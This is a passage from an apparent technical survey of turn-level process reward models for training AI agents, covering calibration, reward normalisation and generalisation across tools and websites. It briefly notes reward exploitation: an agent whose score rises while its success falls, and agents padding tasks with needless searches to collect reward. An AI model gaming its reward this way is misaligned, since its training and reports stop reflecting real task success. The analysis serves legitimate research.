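Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it works just as well when the scores are too high, as long as the order is right.

GRPO ignores some errors too, because it subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. If each score is a linear function of the real value, $M_i = a + bV_i$ with $b$ above 0, then

$$\frac{M_i-\mathrm{mean}(M)}{\mathrm{std}(M)}=\frac{V_i-\mathrm{mean}(V)}{\mathrm{std}(V)}$$

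and both $a$ and $b$ disappear. For example, if three responses are worth 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 and a PRM scores them 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, then $a = 0.65$ and $b = 0.5$, and GRPO makes exactly the same update as with perfect scores.

An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) is consistent with this. The experiment used 16 models with 7 billion parameters each, trained with eight linear corrections to the reward in each of two environments. The choice of correction during training barely affected the results when the final scoring method was held fixed.

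### Errors that change the update

Suppose the PRM gives a score of 0.60 to a turn worth 0.30, and correctly gives 0.50 to another turn.

| Turn | Real value | Score | Correct credit | Credit from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.05 |

The update reinforces turn A, the worse turn. The credits in the last column are small, but GRPO would divide them by a standard deviation of 0.05, giving turn A +1 and turn B −1. Sampling more attempts wouldn't correct this, because the PRM makes the same mistake each time.

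That error puts the turns in the wrong order, so a ranking test would catch it. Some harmful errors leave the order intact. Suppose three states are worth 0.10, 0.40 and 0.90, and the PRM scores them 0.20, 0.80 and 0.95. The middle state's true value is slightly below average, but its score is 0.15 above the average score, so training would encourage the turn that led to it.

The same PRM can also misrank actions when a result is uncertain. An action that leads to the best or the worst of these states with equal probability is worth 0.50 on average, more than one that always leads to the middle state. But the PRM's scores average about 0.58 for the risky action and 0.80 for the safe one. Averages depend on the size of the scores, so a correct ranking of states doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of actions.

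Errors also accumulate when the algorithm adds up the scores. If an agent fails after five useless turns and the PRM gives each turn 0.30 instead of 0, the attempt gets a total of 1.5, more than the final reward of 1 for a success whose turns were scored accurately. If every attempt had five turns with the same error, GRPO would remove it. Random errors do less harm because they partly offset each other. Over 20 turns, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.30 add up to about 1.3, while a constant error of 0.30 adds up to 6. Progress scores computed from a single value estimate avoid this accumulation because the intermediate values cancel when the scores are added.

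### Correcting the scores during training

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, tested what happens when training corrects a reward's calibration as it goes. Their agents solve machine-learning problems, and running every solution on real data is slow. A language model therefore predicts each solution's score instead. The study splits the prediction into the true score, a systematic error $b$ and random noise $\xi$:

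$$\hat r(\tau)=r(\tau)+b(\tau)+\xi(\tau)$$

If $B$ is the largest systematic error and $\sigma$ the largest standard deviation of the noise, the final policy's gap to the best possible score is at most

$$\varepsilon(T)+O(B^2)+O(\sigma^2)$$

where $\varepsilon(T)$ is the gap that would remain after $T$ updates with real rewards. The effect of noise shrinks with smaller updates. The $B^2$ term depends on neither the size nor the number of updates, so longer training can't remove it. This is an upper limit on the damage, and an error shared by a whole group can still cancel.

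The method, WMRL, runs the real solutions in about 10% of the groups. It uses these results to fit a curve from predicted to real scores, and refits the curve after every step. The curve can never slope downwards, so it cannot reverse the order of two predictions. A second correction gives the groups with real scores more weight when the predictions are noisy. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter agent, as average percentiles on competition leaderboards:

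| Reward | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|
| Real scores only | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predicted scores only | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Both, uncorrected | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Both, with calibration | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| Both, with calibration and noise weights | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Calibration alone added 2.6 and 2.2 points, and the gains for a 4-billion-parameter agent were similar. Because the calibration curve preserves the order of the scores, these gains must come from changes in their size. Size matters more here than in ordinary GRPO because the algorithm subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A flat stretch of the curve, for example, gives the same score to predictions that differed without any real difference behind them. The full method also used 349 GPU-hours, compared with 1,174 for training on real scores.

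### Why the right order may not be enough

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that learning is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. If $v$ is the variance of those scores, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as $v^{-1/3}$. A model that ranks three responses correctly but scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can therefore train the policy more slowly than a less accurate model that separates them clearly. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation would enlarge these differences, but also any noise in them.

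The variance of the scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one agent may not be the best for another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a learned reward sometimes worked better than the true reward it was supposed to approximate, because its scores differed more between responses.

Wrong scores don't always harm training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed which responses gain probability in a simplified model of training. Overrating a bad response usually does little damage if its score stays below the current average, or if the policy almost never produces it. Underrating a mediocre response can even help if the policy produces it much more often than the best response, because an accurate score could keep training stuck on the mediocre one for a long time.

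Suppose the refund agent often finds the customer's account but rarely issues the refund. An accurate partial reward for finding the account might keep it focused on that step, while a lower one might help it learn to issue refunds sooner. Shang and colleagues found the same risk when they gave partial rewards for partly correct answers. Their theory covers only single responses, so how often this happens over many turns is an open question.

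### SWE-RM: equal at selection, unequal in training

The best-known evidence that agents need more than a good ranking comes from software engineering. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model to judge whether an agent has fixed a fault in a program. It scores whole trajectories, not turns. It reads the complete attempt and the resulting code change, then answers yes or no. If $p_y$ and $p_n$ are the probabilities it gives to the two answers, the score is

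$$r(\tau)=\frac{p_y}{p_y+p_n}$$

The model has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time, and can read 256,000 tokens. This long context is useful because only 12.5% of the attempts fitted into 32,000 tokens. It was trained on about 100,000 attempts by Qwen and Claude agents, labelled using software tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, picking the highest-scoring of 32 attempts raised one agent's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger agent's from 67.0% to 74.6%.

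Before building the final model, the team compared two smaller-scale versions. Model A raised the success rate by 4.7 points when it picked among attempts, and model B raised it by 4.5. When the models supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, training improved steadily with A but became unstable and collapsed with B.

A's expected calibration error was about a third of B's. But A was also better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, with an AUROC 0.095 higher, so the experiment doesn't isolate calibration. The models also had different training data. Each learned from 20,000 attempts, but A's came from several agents and datasets and had two successes for every failure, while B's came from one dataset and had four failures for every success.

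Another part of the study shows how far ranking and calibration can come apart. The team changed only the ratio of successes to failures in the training data and tested the models on the stronger agent's attempts:

| Successes to failures | AUC | ECE | Success rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1 to 4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1 to 8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

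Calibration error more than quadrupled but selection hardly changed, probably because the models learned the success rate of their training data. Changing the ratio of successes to failures from 2:1 to 1:8 divides the odds of success by 16, which would turn a score of 0.67 into 0.11 without changing the order. The same effect probably explains part of model B's poor calibration, but it can't explain B's lower AUC. Training one agent with the first model in the table and another with the last would be a much cleaner test of calibration than comparing A and B.

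### From calibration error to a wrong gradient

Shum and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation. Let $c(\tau)$ be 1 if an attempt really succeeded and 0 if it didn't. Training should follow the first of these gradients, but with a reward model it follows the second:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(\tau)\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[r(\tau)\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\nabla\log\pi(\tau)$ is the direction that makes the attempt more likely. Among attempts with the same score $r$, the real success rate is $\mathbb{E}[c\mid r]$, so the bias caused by miscalibration is

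$$\Delta_{\text{bias}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\mathbb{E}[c\mid r])\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\big]$$

The paper concludes that a calibrated model has no bias. That is wrong. A model that gives every attempt the average success rate is calibrated, but the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0, so its average gradient is 0 and the agent learns nothing. The full error in the reward has two parts:

$$r-c=(r-\mathbb{E}[c\mid r])+(\mathbb{E}[c\mid r]-c)$$

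The first part is miscalibration. The second comes from giving the same score to attempts with different chances of success, and good calibration does not reduce it.

A high ECE doesn't necessarily mean a large bias. If every score is 0.30 too high, the ECE is 0.30 but $\Delta_{\text{bias}}$ is 0, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0. The bias depends on the direction of the errors as well as their size, and ECE ignores direction.

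The paper's second claim is that miscalibration always increases the variance of the gradient. If $g^*$ is the calibrated gradient for one attempt and $\delta$ the part added by miscalibration, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[g^*+\delta]=\mathrm{Var}[g^*]+\mathrm{Var}[\delta]+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g^*,\delta)$$

Miscalibration can make training noisier, as the paper argues, but it can also reduce the noise, because the last term can be negative. For example, a model that halves every correct score also halves the gradient, which cuts the gradient's variance to a quarter.

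The AUC argument is simpler and stronger. For a share $1-\mathrm{AUC}$ of pairs of one failed and one successful attempt, the reward model scores the failed attempt higher, so comparing the two pushes the agent towards the failed attempt. Best-of-32 selection mostly tests the top of the ranking, while reinforcement learning uses every attempt's score.

### A closer test of calibration

Agnihotri and Kapoor came closer to isolating the effect of calibration, though on mathematics problems rather than agent tasks. They built two judges from the same 27-billion-parameter model, with the same prompt and calibration procedure. The first judge's score came from a specially trained output layer, and the second's came from ordinary token probabilities. On answers from the model being trained, the first judge had an ECE of 0.074 and the second had an ECE of 0.141.

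Training with the better-calibrated judge raised accuracy from 72.2% to 76.8%, and training with the other judge raised it to 75.5%. Halving the calibration error therefore had no clear effect on accuracy (difference 1.3 points, 95% interval −0.5 to +3.1). Training with random rewards gave 72.8%, which shows that most of the improvement came from the information in the judges' scores.

The worse judge's average score was too low by 0.09 to 0.13 throughout training, and any part of that error shared by a whole group would cancel. In 57% of the groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so better scores would have made little difference there.

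The better judge became overconfident on hard problems. When the reward also gave wrong answers some credit for good steps, right answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32 instead of the 1 that an answer key gives. The model trained with this reward scored 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the model trained with the answer key, although that difference too could be due to chance.

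### Do these results carry over to turns?

Poor calibration causes the same basic problem for turn-level models, and it is probably worse there. SWE-RM scores finished code, while a turn-level model has to predict a result that may depend on pages the agent hasn't opened yet. Its errors can also accumulate over the turns, whereas a trajectory-level model makes one error per attempt.

The third difference is that subtracting the group's average score may not remove the PRM's errors at later turns. All the attempts in a group start from the same task, so overrating the whole task raises every score equally, and the subtraction cancels it. By turn 5, though, the attempts have reached different states. If the PRM overrates states with long search results by 0.30 and scores other states correctly, subtracting the average for turn 5 leaves much of the error in place.

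Turns are easier in one respect, because errors that depend only on the state cancel out when Choudhury's method compares several responses from exactly the same state. For that kind of training, the ranking of the responses matters most, and the overall level of the scores hardly matters.

Correcting the scores during training would also take little extra work, since each attempt's result already gives a noisy label for all its turns. But a correction that mostly captures how likely the agent is to succeed at each task, as it did for Hathidara's agents, wouldn't help GRPO, which subtracts that likelihood.

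### Putting process and outcome rewards on one scale

The final reward is usually 0 or 1 and is given once, while each of perhaps 20 turns can earn a score from 0 to 1. Adding the turn scores to the final reward without weighting them lets them dominate the total. One safeguard is to choose score ranges so that no failed attempt can earn more than a successful one.

The reward that trained the best agent in the SWE-RM study works this way. It adds the model's score to 1 if the tests pass, to −0.5 if the agent doesn't finish and to 0 otherwise. Passing attempts therefore earn between 1 and 2, and all others earn at most 1. The algorithm, GSPO, compares attempts as GRPO does but clips the probability of the whole attempt instead of each token's. This combined reward produced 54.8% success on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. That is only 15 more tasks out of 500, but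 the combination was also ahead on four other sets:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The poorly calibrated model clearly harmed training. Shum and colleagues describe it as about as good at picking attempts as the better-calibrated one, but it had a lower AUC and was trained on only 5,000 attempts, so calibration isn't the only possible cause here either.

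The safeguard has a gap when all the attempts in a group fail the tests, because the model's score then decides most of the ranking. The extra reward is most useful in these groups, but its errors also have the most influence there.

### The normalisation in Principle Process Reward

*Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for rewards on individual turns. Its method, Principle Process Reward (PPR), trains search agents with PPO. An 8-billion-parameter judge rates each turn on principles such as whether the agent chose a suitable search query and used the results correctly. A turn that gets 4 points out of 6 scores $m_t = 0.67$. The final reward $R$ is 1 for an exactly right answer and 0 otherwise.

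The normalisation, called ReNorm, starts from the idea of subtracting each reward's average. It assumes that both averages are one half, so the reward for a search turn becomes

$$r_t=m_t+R-1$$

and the answering turn gets $R$. A turn with a score of 0.80 earns +0.80 in a successful attempt and −0.20 in a failed one. In an attempt with $n$ turns, including the answer, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}m_t+nR-(n-1)$$

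A successful attempt always totals at least 1, and a failed one at most 0. The five useless turns that previously scored 1.5 in total would now score −3.5 in a failed attempt.

ReNorm dilutes the judge's error by counting the final result $n$ times instead of once, but it doesn't recalibrate the judge. Two turns in the same attempt still differ by exactly the difference in their scores, including any error. In the earlier example, if turns A and B are each followed directly by the answer, adding the final reward once gives A 0.90 on average and B 1.00. ReNorm gives them 0.20 and 0.50, so B's lead grows from 0.10 to 0.30, compared with 0.60 if the scores were accurate.

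The assumption about the averages can also fail. The average step score in the data used to build the judge's benchmark was 0.652. If an agent succeeds on 10% of tasks, an average search turn receives a reward of 0.652 + 0.10 − 1, or about −0.25, so the agent can avoid losses by not searching. If it succeeds on 80%, each search receives about +0.45 on average, so the agent can increase its total reward by adding unnecessary searches. This hardly matters in the experiments, which allow two or three turns, but it could distort training on tasks with 20 turns.

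The table shows the share of exactly right answers from a 3-billion-parameter agent, averaged over three sets of questions. The figure for final rewards alone is calculated from the paper's results for Search-R1.

| Reward | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Final reward only | 42.9% |
| Turn scores and final reward, not normalised | 38.4% |
| Turn scores rescaled to total between 0 and 1 | 43.6% |
| Turn scores added to the final reward at the end | 44.6% |
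| ReNorm | 49.1% |
| Without the judge's principles | 35.5% |

Without normalisation, training on the turn scores made the agent worse than training on final rewards alone. Normalising the same scores with ReNorm produced a gain of about 6 points. However, normalisation only limits the damage from a bad judge, since removing the principles from the judge again made the agent do worse than with final rewards alone.

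Even the trained judge was right about only 61.3% of steps on a benchmark with nearly equal numbers of good and bad steps. Its main advantage may be reliability, since untrained judges broke the required format in roughly 10% to 30% of cases, which can give good turns low rewards. Across seven question sets, PPR averaged 37.5% with the 3-billion-parameter agent, compared with 32.7% for Search-R1. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, its lead over the best outcome-only method was smaller, at 40.0% to 38.1%.

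### Using turn scores only to explore

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, keep the turn scores out of the main agent's reward altogether. Their PRM gives each turn a score between −1 and 1, and learns to make the scores in an attempt add up to the final reward. Training repeats a cycle:

1. A copy of the agent trains on the PRM's scores for three updates.
2. The copy attempts more tasks, and the algorithm replaces the PRM's scores for these attempts with the real final rewards.
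3. The original agent trains for three updates on final rewards only. Seven eighths of the attempts are its own, and the rest are the copy's most successful ones.

The agent learns from the copy's attempts, but the copy behaves differently from the agent, so the usual clipping range could discard useful data. RSPO moves the centre of the range from 1 to the ratio between the two agents' probabilities.

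These are the success rates without and with RSPO, averaged over three runs:

| Algorithm | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0 → 74.7 | 65.1 → 70.6 | 78.4 → 80.2 | 68.5 → 75.0 |
| GiGPO | 88.8 → 90.4 | 67.4 → 75.3 | 92.4 → 95.3 | 75.3 → 77.3 |
| PPO | 68.0 → 76.6 | 57.3 → 69.3 | 80.7 → 83.1 | 70.6 → 74.0 |

Several of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but all twelve are in the same direction. Only PPO used the scores turn by turn. With GRPO and GiGPO, the copy trained on each attempt's total score.

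RSPO also uses more attempts than plain GRPO, because the copy needs attempts too. Its settings imply 896 for every three updates of the final agent, compared with 384 for GRPO. An ablation on WebShop suggests that the extra attempts don't explain the gain. When the copy trained on final rewards instead of PRM scores, success was 64.1%, close to GRPO's 65.1% and below RSPO's 70.6%. Replaying the agent's own old attempts gave 57.0%. Picking the attempts to replay at random had an even larger effect, reducing success to 12.8%.

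The PRM's scores were a poor reward by themselves. When an agent was trained only on them, its average score kept rising while its success rate rose and then fell (a later section covers deliberate exploitation of scores). RSPO does not correct these errors, but it lets them affect only which attempts are used to train the final agent.

That protection depends on keeping the copy close to the agent. In a separate set of WebShop runs, GRPO succeeded 61.7% of the time and RSPO 66.4%, but training the copy for five or ten updates per cycle removed the gain. Raising the copy's share of the attempts from an eighth to a quarter reduced success to 54.7%, so even attempts with correct final rewards can hurt training if too many come from another policy.

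Adding random noise to the PRM's scores reduced RSPO's success rate to 64.1% at a standard deviation of 0.1 and to 60.9% at 0.3. The percentages are consistent with 128 test attempts; if so, the noisiest run had one fewer success than GRPO. With a bad enough PRM, then, RSPO's extra attempts are wasted, but the agent performs about as well as it would have without them.

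## Where do turn-level reward models fail to generalise?

A PRM is trained on particular tasks, tools and agents, and its scores can become useless when these change. The clearest failures so far involve new subjects and tools. For example, PRMs built for mathematics or web browsing judge tool calls no better than chance. Scores carry over better to new agents, but there is little evidence on whether they carry over to longer tasks.

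A PRM for the refund task could meet four kinds of change:

| What changes | Example | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The PRM learned from mathematics problems | Mostly on written reasoning |
| Tools or websites | Another shop has a different refund form | Several direct tests |
| Agent | A more careful agent takes over | A few, mostly on finished attempts |
| Length | The customer wants refunds for ten orders | None that isolates length |

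These changes often occur together. A new shop may have both unfamiliar forms and longer tasks, so if accuracy drops there, we can't tell which change caused it.

### From mathematics to other subjects

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics PRMs on MMLU-Pro, which has college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each PRM's scores were used to weight a vote among the answers. The table shows the weighted vote's gain in accuracy over a simple majority vote, in percentage points.

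| Subject | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Law | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Philosophy | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| All except mathematics | +0.4 | +0.7 |

Each subject had at most 150 questions, so the figures for single subjects are rough. The last row covers about 1,900 questions and is more reliable.

Zeng and colleagues addressed this by training on more subjects. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to look for the first mistake in each of 84,098 solutions to other MMLU-Pro questions. They then trained a mathematics PRM further on these labels to produce VersaPRM. On law questions, weighting the vote with VersaPRM gave a gain of 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen PRM.

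VersaPRM's training and test questions came from the same 14 subjects, so this shows that training on law helps with law. It doesn't show that the PRM can judge subjects it wasn't trained on. Zeng and colleagues estimate that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels, and the labelling depended on knowing the right answers. When they removed the right answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the labelling prompt, agreement with their own checks fell from 83% to 7% for solutions labelled as fully correct.

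*ContextPRM* (2025) trains a process reward model (PRM) to judge whether each step follows coherently from the previous ones, rather than whether it is correct by the standards of one subject. PRMs trained this way on a single subject transferred well to others. Coherence is a risky training target for agents, though, because a turn that corrects a mistake departs from the earlier turns, and the hidden-state probes in *PAIR* failed on such turns.

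### New tools

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) notes that most PRMs still target work that involves no environment, such as mathematics and code generation. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how well such PRMs judge tool calls. The benchmark has 984 cases (though the sizes of its four parts add up to 987). Each case contains the task history, tool descriptions, a correct next action and an incorrect one. The model must pick the correct action, so guessing would score 50%.

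The cases come from four existing collections of tool-use tasks. In GTA and ToolTalk, an agent followed a reference solution and proposed its own action at one step. If that action differed from the reference, it served as the incorrect action in that case. In BFCL and ToolSandbox, agents attempted whole tasks. A language model then found the first wrong action in each failed attempt and wrote a correction.

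Li and colleagues checked the labels by prompting GPT-5, Gemini-3-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku to judge whether the action labelled correct was really better. They kept cases with three yes answers, dropped cases with three no answers, and had people check some of the rest. Human judgements matched the labels in 96 of 100 randomly chosen cases.

The team also trained three PRMs of its own from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using 542 of the BFCL and ToolSandbox cases:

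- ToolPRM-Base learned by supervised training to name the correct action.
- ToolPRM-CoT learned to write a short explanation first, imitating GPT-5-mini.
- ToolPRM-GRPO started from a supervised model and then trained with GRPO, earning 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

The table shows accuracy on the other 445 cases. It includes Web-Shepherd, a PRM for web browsing (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025).

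| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Web-Shepherd | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
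| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Llemma, mathematics PRM | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

The mathematics and web PRMs averaged 49% to 53%, but their choices weren't simply random. Qwen2.5-Math scored 29.7% on GTA's 118 cases, which is too low to be chance, so it must have systematically rated wrong actions above correct ones.

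A PRM like that can give worse results than using none. Li and colleagues used several PRMs to choose among eight candidates in GTA and BFCL. PRMs with higher benchmark scores improved the search more, while those that scored below 50% often made the results worse than with no PRM.

The three ToolPRMs were trained without any cases from GTA or ToolTalk, so those two parts test transfer to new tools. The untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 64.9% accuracy on them. ToolPRM-Base averaged 51.6% (a relative fall of 20.4%), ToolPRM-CoT 56.0% (a relative fall of 13.6%) and ToolPRM-GRPO 79.0% (a relative rise of 21.8%). Almost all of ToolPRM-Base's drop in accuracy came from GTA.

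Li and colleagues conclude that supervised training overfits to familiar tools and that reinforcement learning produces more robust judgements. The evidence is limited because the training set was small and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since ToolPRM-GRPO also had supervised training. On ToolSandbox, which was familiar, ToolPRM-GRPO did worse than both supervised versions.

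Training on artificial cases for the new tools only partly solved the problem. The team inserted errors into correct GTA and ToolTalk solutions and trained ToolPRM-Base and ToolPRM-GRPO on the resulting data. Both models improved by over 22% on GTA. On ToolTalk, ToolPRM-Base got slightly worse and ToolPRM-GRPO hardly changed.

### Rules that exist in only one environment

ToolPRM-GRPO's lead over the large general models depends entirely on BFCL. Without BFCL, it averages 76.0%, while the three large models average 84% to 85%. On the two parts with tools that were not in its training data, it averages 79%, while the large models average 85% to 92%.

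The large models' BFCL scores of 41% to 46% are strange, because GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-haiku had both helped to verify the labels. Li and colleagues don't explain this. The verification question may have been leading, since the verifiers judged whether a particular action was better, whereas the models in the test chose between two actions in random order. Some of the cases on which the verifiers disagreed may also have had wrong labels.

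Tool-specific rules are another likely cause. In one BFCL case, a user asks the agent to copy some files into a folder called backup_tests. BFCL's copy tool accepts only files and folders in the current directory, so the agent has to change directory first. An ordinary computer would accept a copy command with the files' paths, so a model that relies on its general knowledge of computers will prefer that command, which is wrong here. This would explain why 13 of the 14 models without BFCL training scored below 50%.

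ToolPRM-GRPO reached 86.4% after training on 243 BFCL cases, so the cases must contain some pattern that a model can learn. That pattern could be the rules of the tools, or it could be a difference in style, since a language model annotator wrote the correct actions and the agents wrote the incorrect ones. The search experiment slightly favours the first explanation, because benchmark scores predicted which models would improve the search on BFCL. All the candidates in that search came from an agent, so a preference for the annotator's style would help little.

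If the rules are the cause, a PRM trained on other tools can infer them only from a careful reading of the tool descriptions. It may even have learned the opposite rule. A PRM trained in a shop that saves refund forms automatically could score pressing "save" as a wasted turn, and then penalise it in a shop that loses unsaved forms.

### New websites

Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist of sub-goals for the task. For each candidate action, it then estimates whether each of the $L$ items is complete or in progress, and computes the score

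$$r(s,a)=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big[P_l(\text{yes})+0.5\,P_l(\text{in progress})\big]$$

The score is 0.625 if two of four items are certainly complete and one is certainly in progress. Kim and colleagues trained the reward model on about 40,000 pairs of actions from websites in Mind2Web, a collection of browsing tasks, using right actions from human experts and wrong ones from several language models.

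This PRM transferred well in the team's own tests, which measured how often it ranked the right action above four wrong ones at every step of an attempt. The 8-billion-parameter version did this in 57.5% of attempts at new tasks, 51.3% on new websites, 61.2% on new types of website and 85.0% on WebArena, a separate set of simulated websites. The WebArena test had only 69 steps, and its percentages are consistent with just 20 attempts.

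In *WebArbiter*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found much worse transfer on a larger test of 1,150 steps. The test added AssistantBench, which has open-ended tasks on real websites, and WorkArena, which uses business software. The table shows how often each model ranked the right action above all four wrong ones. The last five rows compare ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Mind2Web data.

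| Model | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| Qwen, untrained | 39.2 | 42.8 | 53.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen, supervised on answers | 60.9 | 52.7 | 56.7 | 52.9 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | 35.8 | 33.6 | 37.9 |
| Qwen, explanations, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
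| WebArbiter | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 |

Web-Shepherd scored 73.7% on Mind2Web but only 25.5% on WorkArena, where guessing would score 20%. The smaller version's advantage over an untrained Qwen model of the same size shrank from 28 points on Mind2Web to 26 on WebArena, 13 on AssistantBench and 2 on WorkArena.

Zhang and colleagues blame the checklists, which they say fail when a page's layout or the meaning of an action changes. Kim and colleagues report a related error, in which the PRM's checklist includes a feature the website doesn't have, such as a filter. A checklist can also be too coarse. In the refund task, the item "enter the order number" might count as complete even if the number is wrong.

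The source of the correct actions may be another cause. In Mind2Web, they came from human demonstrations in both training and testing. In the environments that Zhang and colleagues added, they came from successful attempts by agents. If Web-Shepherd had partly learned to tell people's actions from models' actions, it would lose that advantage in the new environments. That ability might also explain some of its success in the original WebArena test, where people wrote the correct actions and the model received a reference checklist for each task. Neither study tested this explanation.

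WebArbiter compares two actions without using a checklist. It works out principles for judging the task from the instruction and the current page, then chooses the action that fits them better. Zhang and colleagues first trained it to imitate 10,000 explanations by OpenAI's o3 model, then used reinforcement learning on about 20,000 more pairs of actions.

The comparison of training methods for the web models complicates the conclusion from *ToolPRMBench*. Reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen's score on Mind2Web by 47 points but made it worse than the untrained model on WebArena and AssistantBench. Reinforcement learning rewards any cue that picks the right action in training, including cues that work only on the training websites. Supervised training on answers, which had hurt the ToolPRMs on unfamiliar tools, helped the web models in all three unfamiliar environments. The web models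 had 30,000 training pairs, compared with 542 for the ToolPRMs, and that difference may matter more than the choice of algorithm.

Predicting what an action will do is another way to improve transfer. A common Web-Shepherd error was to give scrolling a low score when the next screen would have shown the information the agent needed. The reward models in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) also take a prediction of the page after each action as input. They were trained on the same collection as Web-Shepherd, without explanations or reinforcement learning. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, they scored higher than Web-Shepherd and the general models, and nearly as high as WebArbiter.

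### Transfer between games and household tasks

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) found better transfer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld (simulated science experiments), using value labels from tree search. An untrained Llama agent then made five attempts at each task in six unfamiliar environments, and the reward model chose one. The agent scored higher this way than with a single attempt in five of the six environments. Its score rose from 52.1 to 70.6 in BabyAI, which resembles ALFWorld's household tasks, but fell from 37.7 to 33.3 on a set of planning puzzles.

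The reward model was little help outside agent tasks. When it chose among five solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 81.1% for a single solution. On harder problems, accuracy was 49.2% with the reward model and 48.4% for a single solution. These small changes suggest that the model can't tell good solutions from bad ones, since a useful reward model should raise accuracy when it has five solutions to choose from. Xia and colleagues instead take them as a sign that the model has learned general reasoning.

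Another experiment suggests that the reward model judges attempts mostly by the agent's actions. Removing the agent's reasoning and the environment's replies from the model's input lowered the average score over all nine environments only from 61.5 to 58.3. In a maze, where the right move depends on the agent's position, the score fell from 80 to 44. A model that has learned which actions usually appear in successful attempts may do well in a similar game and fail where the same action can be right or wrong depending on the situation.

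### Scoring another agent's turns

Suppose a PRM learned to predict one agent's chances of success, and a developer uses it to score a different agent. Its error for the new agent has two parts:

$$M-Q^{\text{new}}=\big(M-Q^{\text{old}}\big)+\big(Q^{\text{old}}-Q^{\text{new}}\big)$$

When a PRM trained on an old agent scores a new one, its error has two parts. The first is its error in estimating the old agent's chance of success, which may be large in situations that agent rarely reached. The second is the old agent's chance minus the new agent's, which remains even if the PRM estimates the old agent's chance perfectly. If a wrong order number leaves the old agent with a 0.20 chance and a more careful new agent with 0.45, the second part is −0.25.

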